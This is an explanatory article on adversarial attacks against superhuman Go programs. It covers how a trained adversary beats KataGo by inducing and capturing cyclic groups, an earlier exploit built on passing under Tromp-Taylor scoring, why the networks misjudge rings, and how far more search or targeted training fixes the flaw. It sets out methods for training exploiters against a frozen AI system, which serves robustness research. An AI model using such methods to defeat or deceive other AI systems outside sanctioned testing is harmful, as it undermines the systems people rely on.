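The hardest classical Go problems are an imperfect test of a program because their accepted solutions are uncertain. For example, AlphaZero-type programs have not definitively settled one famous problem from the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, an eighteenth-century Japanese collection. When a program's answer to such a problem differs from the published solution, either could be wrong.

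*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives exact answers for simpler problems. Its solver must prove that a group lives against every possible reply. It counts a group as alive only if the opponent could not capture it even by playing unlimited moves in a row. To keep the proof manageable, the solver works out which area of the board affects each result and ignores enemy moves outside it. The solver uses a neural network to choose where to search first, but the network's value estimates cannot determine the answer.

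The solver proved 83 of 106 problems from Cho Chikun's *Life and Death Dictionary*, with five minutes for each. Shih and colleagues then compared the network's estimates with the proven results for seven of them.

The clearest errors involved ishi-no-shita, or "under the stones", in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones, then plays in the space they leave and captures some of the opponent's stones. In one problem Black can live this way, but at a position along the winning line the network's value was 0.99 in White's favour, on a scale from −1 to +1. In another, White can live by sacrificing three stones, but after White's correct first move the network's value was 0.99 in Black's favour. By the usual conversion, each value means a 99.5% chance for the side that actually fails. The policy output was more useful in the second problem, where it ranked the correct first move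 second with a probability of 11%. Further search in that problem eventually changed the value from 0.99 to −0.95.

Shih and colleagues suggest that such patterns were too rare in the training data, and propose adding more. The proofs establish, without relying on another program's evaluation, that the network's near-certainty was wrong in these positions. They don't show how often a superhuman program makes the same mistake, because the network had only five blocks and was trained specifically on life-and-death problems, and a strong amateur chose the seven examples partly because they were unusual.

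The solver's answers also differed from the book's in two problems. In one, the solver found a way to live that is wrong by the book's standard, which is stricter because it also considers how much territory is secured. In the other, the book gives a single correct first move, and the solver proved that another first move also works. The network's estimates were inaccurate for the first two moves of both solutions and correct only from the third.

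## How does a weak player beat KataGo with a ring of stones?

A strong program seldom loses a game by misreading a ladder, because few opponents can steer play towards a position where the mistake is decisive. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a program that learns only to beat one particular opponent, against KataGo. It steers nearly every game towards a mistake other than a misread ladder. The adversary plays at a beginner's level, yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo far stronger than the best human. It gets KataGo to build a cyclic group, a large group whose stones form a closed ring around other stones, and then captures that group.

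### The attack on the board

1. The attacker makes a small group in an area that KataGo controls.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside, which cuts it off from KataGo's other groups.
4. The attacker fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures it.

The invented position below shows the end of step 3 in miniature. KataGo is Black (X) and the attacker is White (O).

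```
.  .  .  .  X  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  X  .  .  .  .
.  O  O  O  c  O  O  O  .
O  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  O
O  X  a  O  O  O  O  X  O
O  X  O  .  O  .  O  X  O
O  X  O  O  O  O  b  X  O
O  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  O
.  O  O  O  O  O  O  O  .
```

The black ring has three liberties, at a, b and c. If Black plays c, the ring connects to the black stones above it and escapes. If White plays c first, only a and b are left. Black cannot gain liberties by capturing the white group inside, because that group has two eyes, so White can fill a and b without hurrying and capture all 20 stones. The capture changes the score by more than 40 points. Rings in real games are usually larger and have more liberties, so KataGo has many turns to save them, but it generally plays elsewhere.

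*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives human players a recipe with the same steps. It advises them to keep taking the ring's liberties even when a count suggests they will lose the race, because the program tends to spend its turns on small, safe moves elsewhere.

An expert player on the team analysed one of the adversary's games, in which KataGo played Black and used 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo put its own chances of winning above 90% before move 10. From move 20 the adversary built a small group that any normal player would have considered dead. Elsewhere it stayed close to the edges and let KataGo take the centre. At move 74 it began to surround the ring of black stones around its small group, which took more than 100 moves to finish. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move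 and won by a huge margin. The analysis suggests that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move.

### How the adversary learned the attack

The adversary learned by playing against KataGo, whose network was frozen, rather than against itself. The adversary's own network started from random values and had only six blocks, compared with 40 in the strongest network it attacked. It trained only on its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Wang and colleagues let the adversary evaluate any position with KataGo's network but gave it no access to the network's parameters.

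They also changed the tree search, which normally models the opponent as a copy of the program and so has little reason to set this trap. If the program can detect the danger to the ring, the simulated opponent can too, and will save it. The adversary's search instead samples KataGo's replies from KataGo's own policy network. If that network gives a probability of 2% to the only move that saves the ring, about 98 of every 100 simulations that reach the position continue with the ring undefended, so the search gives the trap a high value. This method models KataGo well when it plays without search but underestimates it when it searches.

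The adversary started as a network with random values, which would lose every game to a strong KataGo, so it trained in 28 stages of increasing difficulty. It first faced 11 successive KataGo networks without search, from a very early one to the strongest available. It then faced the strongest network searching with 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. It advanced once it won more than half its games, or three quarters in the later stages.

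The adversary was not given the ring strategy but found it during training, and Wang and colleagues did not know of the weakness until training had finished. Sample games from different stages of training show how the strategy developed. The team's expert could recognise no pattern in the early wins. Later, the adversary got KataGo to build a large group with few liberties, surrounded by single stones that KataGo could have captured. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. The adversary then switched mainly to rings, and it began to win consistently against deeper search once its traps took more moves to close.

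Training the adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, or roughly six years. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network took at least 15,881 days, so the attack used about 14% as much computing. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The attack therefore needed much less computing than training a better Go program, but still a large amount.

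### It beats KataGo and loses to beginners

In the table of main results, "patched" means KataGo could not pass early, which blocked an older attack. The novice was Tony Wang, one of the paper's lead authors.

| Opponent | Visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, patched | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| KataGo, patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
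| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 142 | 3.5% |
| Human novice | not applicable | 2 | 0% |

The adversary's games against KataGo were rarely close. In the sample on the project's page *Cyclic attack*, most of its wins at 4,096 visits were by more than 100 points, and its two losses were by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it has almost nothing if the ring survives. It won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the sizes on which it built rings.

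KataGo's few wins are not good evidence that it recognised the danger. The team's expert examined ten of them and found a complete or nearly complete ring in every one. In four, the adversary missed a chance to capture the ring. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, but usually with moves it might have played anyway to tidy up a won game.

Wang beat the same adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary also played over 2,300 games against the public during a month on KGS, an online Go server, and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. In all these games it predicted its opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo, which put it at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would have helped much, because the attack often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

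The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. Elo ratings cannot represent this loop because they give each player a single number. A 97.3% win rate would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, and therefore far above every human, although beginners can beat it.

The loop is possible because the adversary's moves work only if the opponent neglects the ring. A beginner who notices the danger, or who plays safe when ahead, keeps the large lead the adversary has given away. One of the earliest KataGo networks resisted a version of the attack that defeated the strongest network when it played without search. The team's expert thought the early network had not detected the trap either, but had made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do.

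### KataGo's confidence during a lost game

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. In some games it swung wildly first, in one case for more than 20 moves during a fight over repeated captures. The adversary's estimates were less extreme and changed more slowly.

Wang and colleagues measured the error with a standard penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that KataGo gave to the actual result. The penalty is 0.69 for an estimate of 50%, and 4.6 for a player that gives itself a 99% chance and then loses. In the games KataGo lost at 4,096 visits, the average penalty stayed well above its usual level in self-play until about 40 or 50 moves before the end. Games often continued long after the capture. In the game the expert analysed, play went on for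 109 moves after the ring was beyond saving.

For much of the game, though, KataGo's evaluation of the position as winning was correct, and its prediction of the result failed because it went on to neglect the ring. The 99% may even have been accurate for self-play, in which neither side would have attacked the ring.

Once KataGo had missed its last chance, its estimate was wrong. In 25 games it lost with relatively little search, the fastest possible capture came an average of 6.4 moves after that point, similar to the eight-move delay in AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol. The delay can be much longer. In one game that a human won with the same method, the ring was beyond saving at move 189, but the program did not resign until the capture at move 237.

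### Humans can copy the attack

The human in that game was Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team. Pelrine is one level below the top amateur ranking, according to the Financial Times, but would normally have no chance against these programs. Pelrine learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help.

The project's page *Human games* records that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for his win rate runs from about 68% to almost 100%, though even 68% would be extraordinary for an amateur.

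Pelrine also won after giving the same program a handicap of up to nine extra stones, placed on the board before play begins. A professional with a nine-stone handicap would be almost certain to beat anyone. Pelrine then beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. In the KataGo game, described in a talk by Wang and colleagues, Pelrine was about 50 points behind when KataGo completed its ring. KataGo missed numerous chances to stop the encirclement and resigned at move 210.

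Other players have repeated the attack. *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023) reports that the Go teacher Nick Sibicky demonstrated it in a video. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that enthusiasts used it against the programs Fine Art and Sai. The adversary had therefore found a general strategy that people could understand, not just a sequence of moves that happened to beat one network.

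The adversary itself did much worse against other programs, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It had not trained against either program and was still predicting their moves as if they were KataGo. One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* took the results as a sign that the weakness was mostly KataGo's. Tony Wang replied that the adversary had used the ring attack in the games it won, and that even a 3.5% win rate against the world's top player would imply a rating among the best 250 players. The commenter then withdrew the objection.

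In the same discussion, Wu reported that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third independent program, MiniGo, all badly misjudged test positions with cyclic groups. The low win rates therefore probably reflect how hard it was for an adversary trained on KataGo to set the trap against a different opponent.

In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* (2022), Wu wrote that he had seen Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo struggle with cyclic groups a couple of years earlier. Such groups are so rare in normal games that the error seemed to matter little in practice, but the adversary showed that an opponent could produce them in almost every game.

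### The passing attack and the objection to it

Wang and colleagues' first draft, in November 2022, described a different attack. The adversary secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, and scattered a few stones there that KataGo could easily have captured. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too.

Computer Go is usually scored automatically under Tromp-Taylor rules, which count an empty area for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The scattered stones therefore kept most of KataGo's territory from counting, and the adversary won with its corner. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search.

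KataGo was again extremely confident. It passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move on the board, its value network always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning and predicted that it would win by about 135 points on average, but it was one pass away from losing by about 86.

Many Go players were unimpressed because two humans would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and that KataGo had won. "They just beat the server, or the ruleset," one wrote in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* (2022), a thread on an online Go server's forum. Wu called the result valid, but pointed out that it depended on rules that humans don't use and worked only when KataGo searched very little.

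Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had lost under the rules it was set to play. It had trained under many rule sets, most often under this one, and its network receives the rules as part of its input. They had also turned off the settings that make KataGo pass early to please human opponents.

Critics in the LessWrong thread *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais* pointed to a small difference between KataGo's training rules and standard Tromp-Taylor rules. The training rules ignore dead stones inside a territory when the groups surrounding it would survive without being defended. One of the paper's authors replied that KataGo's groups in these games did not meet that condition, so KataGo would have lost under the training rules too. Another commenter noted that KataGo stopped passing when it searched more, which would make no sense if passing were correct under its rules.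 One critic then accepted that KataGo had played badly in an unfamiliar kind of position.

The passing attack therefore exposed a real error with little practical importance. With an accurate model of KataGo's search, the adversary won 88% of games at 8 visits per move but only 8% at 16. Wang and colleagues then wrote the patch, which forbids KataGo to pass while it still has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The team then trained a new adversary against that version, and this adversary learned the ring attack. The scoring objection does not apply to this attack, because the adversary captures the ring.

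### Is KataGo still superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* bases its title on Pelrine's wins, arguing that the best programs are not superhuman if strong human players can beat them. An early version of the essay also described Go as "unsolved". The wording changed after commenters objected that a game is solved only when the result of perfect play is known, which was never true of Go.

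A more substantial objection was that a program, not a human, had found the strategy, using a method like KataGo's and a large amount of computing. The essay's author compared this to a chess player who prepares for an opponent with a computer and still deserves credit for the win. The critic replied that the comparison is doubtful if the player can consult a perfect simulation of the opponent millions of times. No human champion has faced such preparation, so nobody knows how well one would withstand it.

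The critic is right that Pelrine's wins don't show that humans understand Go better than KataGo overall. But where the strategy came from doesn't affect whether KataGo can defend against it, and a person who has learned the strategy can win without further help.

The people closest to the research have qualified the word "superhuman". In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Adam Gleave, one of the paper's lead authors, said the team now uses "typically superhuman". Wu said strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

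Wu's distinction can be stated exactly. Let w(s) be KataGo's win rate against an opponent who plays strategy s, and let p(s) be how often it meets that strategy:

average case = Σ p(s) × w(s)

worst case = the lowest w(s) for any strategy s

KataGo's average win rate against ordinary human opponents is close to 100%. A strategy that it almost never meets hardly changes that average, however badly KataGo does against it. At 4,096 visits, KataGo wins 2.7% of its games against the adversary, so its worst-case win rate is at most 2.7%, and a strategy that nobody has found yet could make it lower.

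## Why does the network misjudge rings while judging almost everything else well?

KataGo loses to the ring attack because its value network rates a ring as safe when the opponent can capture it. The leading explanation, which Wu proposed in an online discussion in 2023, is that the network has learned to count liberties in a way that works for almost every group but fails when a group forms a large closed loop, and that such loops are so rare that training hardly penalises the mistake. Experiments confirm that the loop itself triggers the error. But nobody has found the faulty count inside a network, and a program with a different kind of network makes the same mistake.

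### Counting liberties from stone to stone

To judge a fight, a network needs at least a rough count of each group's liberties. A person can trace the group's outline and count the empty points next to it. A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring points, so information about a distant liberty has to travel along the group, one step per layer. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. Each layer also has its own parameters, so training has to shape each step separately.

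A simple scheme would pass running totals along the group:

1. At each stone, the layer takes the total that arrives from one side, adds the stone's own liberties, and passes the result on to the other side.
2. Totals travel in every direction at once, in separate channels.
3. To estimate the liberties of the whole group, the network adds the totals that reach a stone from all sides to that stone's own liberties.

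Suppose black stones lie in a row, and a stone M in the middle has no liberties of its own. The stones to its west have one liberty in total and those to its east have two, so M receives totals of 1 and 2, and the network correctly gets 3. The scheme also works for a group with branches, because each liberty's contribution can reach M by only one route. The network could count an empty point twice if it touches two stones of the group, but a layer or two can detect that local pattern and correct for it.

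Now suppose the row's ends join to form a ring of 20 stones with the same three liberties. The totals that reach M from the west and the east have each come all the way round the ring, so each includes all three liberties. The network adds 3 and 3 and gets 6. Further layers could make the count worse, because the totals continue to circulate. A 40-block network has about 80 convolutional layers, enough for a total to go round this ring four times.

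This mistake could easily decide a capturing race. Suppose a black ring with three liberties surrounds a white group with four, the two groups share no liberties, and neither has an eye. White needs three moves to capture the ring and Black needs four to capture the white group, so White wins the race even if Black moves first. If the ring had six liberties, Black could play two moves elsewhere and still win. Rescuing the ring would therefore seem unnecessary if the network mistook three liberties for six, and KataGo does usually play elsewhere while the adversary closes in.

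To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it has already counted. Similarly, code that explores a set of connected points needs a list of the points it has visited, or it may go round a loop forever. Code without the list is simpler and still works on every shape that has no loop.

Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, don't cause this trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and it appears in nearly every game. Wu's explanation applies to large rings that are not already safe for some other reason. He said he was more than 70% confident that the main causes are the local workings of convolutional networks and the shortage of examples. He was less sure of the details and acknowledged that he had no direct confirmation of the counting rule.

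### Breaking the ring

The best evidence for Wu's explanation comes from small changes to positions that KataGo misjudges. Wu found that in many positions from the adversary's games, the error disappeared when he edited the board to break the ring, even if the group inside remained surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or between it and the inner group. A participant in the discussion doubted the explanation because KataGo can solve other life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supported his explanation, because KataGo fails consistently only when there is a large loop.

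Wang and colleagues tested this with matched pairs of positions. In a pair they built by hand, swapping the colours of two adjacent stones completes or breaks the ring without changing the score, the number of liberties of any group, which groups live, or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two boards very differently. Their evaluations also differed greatly for a pair based on a real game, in which changing the colour of one stone broke the ring and altered the score by at most one point. Since the correct evaluation hardly changes within each pair, these tests are strong evidence that the ring causes the error. They don't identify the rule the network uses, because any rule that fails on rings would produce the same result.

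The team also compared the 40-block network's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces, on the two positions of each pair to find where its calculations diverge. At layer 26 of about 41, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly between the intact and the broken ring. Earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The same channels differed less strongly in a pair where the ring was alive anyway. As a control, the team made an irrelevant change to a position whose ring was already broken, and these channels showed no unusual difference. The channels also differed between the original network and a later version trained on ring positions, which suggests that this training altered the part of the calculation that rings affect.

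A late divergence fits Wu's explanation, because a count needs many layers to travel round a large ring, but it would fit other explanations too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the error may begin before layer 26. When they compared nine versions of the network, those that had trained on rings began to differ clearly from the rest at around layer 21. The channels at layer 26 also changed across the entire board, even far from the ring. This looks more like an evaluation of the whole position than a count passing from stone to stone. Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that he added a mechanism that combines information from the whole board within a single layer, so KataGo can spread such an evaluation quickly.

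The comparison also can't show that these channels cause the wrong estimate. Copying channel values from one ring position into another, as Du did with ladders, would be more informative than comparing activations. If copying the values from the broken ring into the intact one corrected the estimate, the error would have to pass through these channels.

More recent research on game-playing networks has developed methods that could help, but has concentrated on other questions. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studies how much individual parts of an eight-layer chess network affect the scores it gives to moves. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, the most influential layers are deeper at higher skill levels. Chess suits this work because strong engines can check the network's answers. Rings would suit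 it too, because anyone can count a group's liberties exactly.

### Are eyes counted twice as well?

One difficulty with the simplest version of Wu's explanation is that KataGo receives liberty counts as input, so it shouldn't need to work out how many empty points touch a ring. But the network still has to estimate how many moves a capture would realistically take, which can differ from that count. Leela Zero, which receives only the positions of the stones, also misjudges rings, so KataGo's special inputs don't cause the error.

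In comments under *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu recommends that researchers look at eyes before liberties. His experiments suggested that the network makes the same mistake with eyes, passing a partial count round the ring several times until the group seems to have two. This would explain KataGo's extreme confidence better than a miscount of liberties. A group with two eyes is alive whatever surrounds it, and this holds almost without exception in the training games. A group with many liberties can still die if it has no eyes and the groups around it are alive, so a high liberty count should not always produce near-certainty. Eyes would also be easier to study, because the network only needs to count to two.

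Another rule about eyes fails on rings, but in the opposite direction. An eye is false if the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it to keep the surrounding stones connected. In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives the rule of thumb that an eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. In a ring, however, the stones on either side of the eye may also connect the long way round, in which case the owner never has to fill it. Players call a group that lives with two such eyes a two-headed dragon. A network that relied on the rule of thumb would judge this living group dead, whereas the adversary exploits doomed rings that KataGo judges alive.

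The network may therefore have several useful rules that all fail on loops, rather than a single faulty count. In the same interview, Wu says people "are not entirely sure" why neural networks make this kind of mistake. He adds that the two-headed dragon also confuses human players at first, but that they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

### Does a different architecture avoid the error?

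If the error came entirely from passing information only between neighbouring points, a network without that restriction should judge rings correctly. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, a type of transformer originally designed for images. They trained it from scratch on games it played against itself, so it could not have picked up the error from a convolutional program's games. It still lost to ring attacks and misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11. They concluded that convolutional networks are not the cause.

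This shows that convolutional networks aren't the only ones that make the mistake, but architecture could still affect how often they make it. The transformer had only 16 layers, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper one might do better. Ju and colleagues found that a ten-block network with some transformer blocks defended better against the ring adversary than one with only convolutional blocks, although it remained vulnerable. The team behind the adversary also tried convolutional layers that cover a wider area, which didn't help. That test was less conclusive because the network trained on old KataGo games instead of games it played itself.

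Before the transformer experiment, Wu said he didn't know whether a transformer would do better. Part of his explanation could still be right despite the result. A transformer receives information from all the stones at once, but it still has to work out which of them are connected, and this may take several steps. Adding up liberties without checking for duplicates could be the easier method for a transformer to learn too, but nobody has shown that it uses such a method.

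KataGo began offering transformer networks in summer 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the strongest of them misreads complicated fights less often. This is encouraging, but large rings are much rarer in training than ordinary fights, so better play in fights doesn't show whether the networks judge rings correctly.

With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining candidate. *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that the strategy of Go itself may also contribute. Tseng and colleagues note that Ju and colleagues' networks learned from existing games by humans and convolutional programs, not from their own self-play. Those networks were still vulnerable, so a network can acquire the error without playing itself. Large rings are rare in human games too, so the shortage of examples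 is the most plausible common factor.

A shortage of examples doesn't fully explain the misjudgments, because later versions of KataGo trained on many positions with rings and still misjudged new kinds of ring. A person can usually learn from a few examples why a ring is in danger, then apply the idea to rings of other shapes. Nobody has explained why the networks generalise so much less than people do, despite training on far more examples.

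### Why training tolerates the error

Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. In professional Go they are so unusual that a notable case often makes the news. A simple calculation shows how little such positions affect training. Suppose the network misjudges a ring in 0.05% of training positions, each time giving a 99% chance to the side that goes on to lose. KataGo's training uses the logarithmic penalty, which is 4.6 for each such error, so together they add the following to the average loss:

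0.0005 × −ln(0.01) ≈ 0.0005 × 4.6 ≈ 0.0023

For comparison, a network that always gave one side an 80% chance of winning, and was right 80% of the time, would have an average loss of 0.50. The errors on rings would increase this by less than half a percent. Reducing the loss on ordinary positions by 1% would lower the average by 0.005, about twice as much as correcting every error on rings.

Even 0.05% is probably too high, because a game that contains a ring also contains many positions from before it formed, and the network doesn't misjudge every ring. Wu later started a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. Within two months, the network's evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically. He took this as evidence that rings had previously appeared in a much smaller share of games, since otherwise the network would already have learned from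 them.

The calculation also shows why training can settle on the wrong rule. Consider two ways to count a group's liberties:

- **Distinct points:** count each empty point next to the group once.
- **Running totals:** add up the liberties along the group, without checking whether the total already includes them.

The two rules give the same answer for every group without a large loop. If they agree on 99.95% of training positions, only the remaining 0.05% can favour counting distinct points, and judging those correctly reduces the average loss by at most about 0.0023. Counting distinct points also requires the network to store more information. If using that capacity on common positions would reduce the average loss by more than 0.0023, training would favour running totals. The average loss therefore can't be used to tell which rule a network has learned.

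### A repetition rule that almost never matters

Tseng and colleagues found another error that has a similar cause but doesn't involve rings. One of their adversaries, which they call the gift adversary, beats a KataGo network from December 2023 by getting it to give away two stones for no benefit. The invented position below shows the basic shape, with the lower row on the edge of the board. KataGo is White (O) and the adversary is Black (X).

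```
.  X  X  X  O  O  .
.  X  a  O  c  O  .
```

KataGo, playing White, can connect at c but instead plays a, which leaves two white stones with a single liberty at c. Black plays c and captures both. The new black stone has only one liberty, at the point between a and c, so White would normally capture it by playing there. But the superko rule forbids that move because it would restore the board to its position before White played a. In its games, the adversary arranges the surrounding stones so that the exchange saves one of its dead groups, which badly damages KataGo's position.

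The same shape is usually harmless because players place the stones in a different order. Suppose White played first at a and then in the middle. After Black captures both stones, White's recapture leaves a white stone in the middle and none at a. This board position has not occurred before, so the move is legal. The network has therefore seen many similar shapes in which White could recapture, and very few in which the superko rule forbade it.

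KataGo's network had the information it needed, since its input includes the version of the superko rule in force and marks the moves that the rule forbids. Wu changed the version of the rule in positions from the gift adversary's games, and the network's direct output stayed the same. This is stronger evidence than the losses alone that the network wasn't applying the rule, because a network that applied it should change its estimate when the recapture becomes legal. Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from the many positions in which the rule is irrelevant.

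This explains why the network doesn't rate the gift as dangerous, but not why KataGo offers it. Tseng and colleagues point out that the move wouldn't help KataGo even without the superko rule. Perhaps a program with a large lead rates many moves as almost equally good, so a small error in its estimates can make it choose a pointless one. According to Wu, older KataGo networks also misjudge positions from these games, so the error isn't unique to the network that the adversary trained against.

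### Why self-play doesn't correct the error

The missing examples would soon appear if one player regularly attacked rings, but in self-play the same network plays both sides. When one copy of KataGo forms a ring, the other copy also rates it as safe, so its search gives low values to the moves that would surround the ring. The ring then survives, which appears to confirm the network's estimate.

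This makes the penalty for the error even smaller than in the earlier calculation, which assumed that the owner of every misjudged ring goes on to lose. Suppose instead that the opponent captures only one in five of the rings it could capture. A 99% estimate for the owner is then right four times in five, and its average penalty is about 0.93. The best possible estimate is 80%, with an average penalty of 0.50. If rings make up 0.05% of positions, correcting the estimate lowers the average loss by only about 0.0002, a tenth of the earlier figure. The corrected network would still give the owner an 80% chance of winning, even though a competent opponent could always capture the ring.

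Game theory gives some reason to expect more from self-play. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of it provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a game like Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, nobody can exploit a player who follows such a strategy. The exploitability of a strategy π measures how far it falls short of this:

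exploitability(π) = the best average result any opponent can achieve against π − the result when both sides play perfectly

Nobody can calculate exactly how exploitable a Go program is, but an adversary's results give a lower bound. The classic proof that self-play converges assumes that each player repeatedly finds the best response to the other's past play. KataGo's training finds only the improvements that its own search can detect, and that search relies on the same value network that misjudges rings.

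Self-play can also fail to settle when strategies form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that such loops become less common in games like Go as players get stronger, which would make them less of a concern for KataGo. But their adversary shows that a loop can still exist at a superhuman level.

Self-play occasionally produces a game in which one copy captures a ring, perhaps while pursuing some other aim, but the network can learn about only one kind of ring from that game. As Wu explains in the Go Magic interview, capturing races vary in the number of each side's liberties, the number of liberties the groups share, the size of their eyes, and whether there are fights over repeated captures. A race may also involve three or four groups at once. Each combination can require a different judgment, and ordinary self-play rarely produces even one example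 with a large ring.

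## Can more search or more training remove the error?

Neither more search nor more training has removed the error so far. In tests up to 2024, KataGo lost fewer games to ring attacks when it searched more, and after training on ring positions it beat the original adversary almost every time. But whenever researchers retrained an adversary against the improved network, the adversary again won a large share of its games, usually still by capturing a ring.

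### Win rates against deeper search

Wang and colleagues tested the original adversary against a KataGo network from June 2022 as they raised the number of visits per move. The adversary won 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits against the version patched against early passing. Against the unpatched version, it won 97.3% at 4,096 visits, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two results date from 2023 and rest on only 50 games each, with 95% confidence intervals of about 69% to 91% and about 58% to 84%. The drop from 97.3% is therefore clear, but the difference between one million and ten million visits could be chance.

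The adversary used only 600 visits per move. More visits did not help and may have hurt, which suggests that the adversary's wins depend on KataGo's error and not on reading further ahead than KataGo.

Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. A game with 125 KataGo moves would last more than five days, and KataGo would still probably lose. Wang and colleagues concluded that search makes the program more robust but isn't a practical defence by itself.

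Elo ratings show how little the extra search achieved. A win rate corresponds to this difference in rating:

Elo difference = 400 × log₁₀(win rate / loss rate)

By this formula, KataGo performed about 623 points below the adversary at 4,096 visits and 164 points below it at ten million. That is a gain of 459 points over slightly more than 11 doublings of the search, so each doubling added about 41 points on average. KataGo's training site estimates that doubling a network's speed, and so its search in a given time, adds roughly 150 to 250 points in ordinary play. That estimate accompanies ratings from games with several hundred visits per move. Extra search usually helps less at higher visit counts, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates how much less it helps against the adversary than in ordinary play.

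### How the search misses the capture

Deeper search can still miss the capture because the policy and value outputs have the same error, and the PUCT formula uses both to allocate visits.

Suppose the opponent can capture KataGo's ring by filling four more liberties, and only one move still saves it. KataGo is far ahead and the value network rates the ring as safe, so almost every move, including the saving move, gets an estimated value of about 0.99. When the values are equal, the formula distributes visits roughly in proportion to the policy probabilities. If the policy network gives the saving move a probability of 1% and an ordinary move 50%, the ordinary move gets about 50 times as many visits, and KataGo plays it.

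The search would reject the ordinary move only if it found that the move loses the ring. To find this, it has to follow the opponent's four liberty-filling moves. But the simulated opponent relies on the same network, which rates those moves as nearly useless. If each has a policy probability of 5%, and KataGo keeps playing elsewhere, the share of the ordinary move's visits that follow all four is:

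0.05⁴ ≈ 0.000006

If the ordinary move gets 4,000 visits, the search will almost certainly never reach the capture, whereas about six in a million visits would. Those few visits can begin to correct the estimate. They raise the average for the opponent's last liberty-filling move, which then attracts more visits, and the correction moves back up the line one move at a time. The network's evaluation may also start to reflect the danger slightly earlier, when the ring has only one or two liberties left. This is why more search helps at all, and why KataGo's estimate tends to collapse shortly before the capture. But each additional move the capture requires makes it much harder to find. In this example, a fifth liberty-filling move would reduce the share of visits that reach the capture by another factor of 20.

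An attacker can use this by making KataGo's last chance to save the ring come more moves before the capture. *Positional adversarial training*, a page of annotated games on the attack project's website, notes that some adversaries leave plenty of liberties for the groups that surround the ring. KataGo can often save the ring by capturing one of those groups, but if they have many liberties, it has to start sooner, so its search has to look further ahead.

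### Training on ring positions

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's main training run began playing about 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions with a ring attack already under way. Online players then found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. Wu added positions with those rings, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

The training worked well against the original adversary, which had won every game against the patched June 2022 network when that network played without search. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack project's website, reports that a May 2023 network playing without search beat this adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games. With just 32 visits per move, the May 2023 network won all 50 games.

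Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, this time against networks that had learned from ring positions. The extra training used the equivalent of 1,155 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, although it set them up slightly differently.

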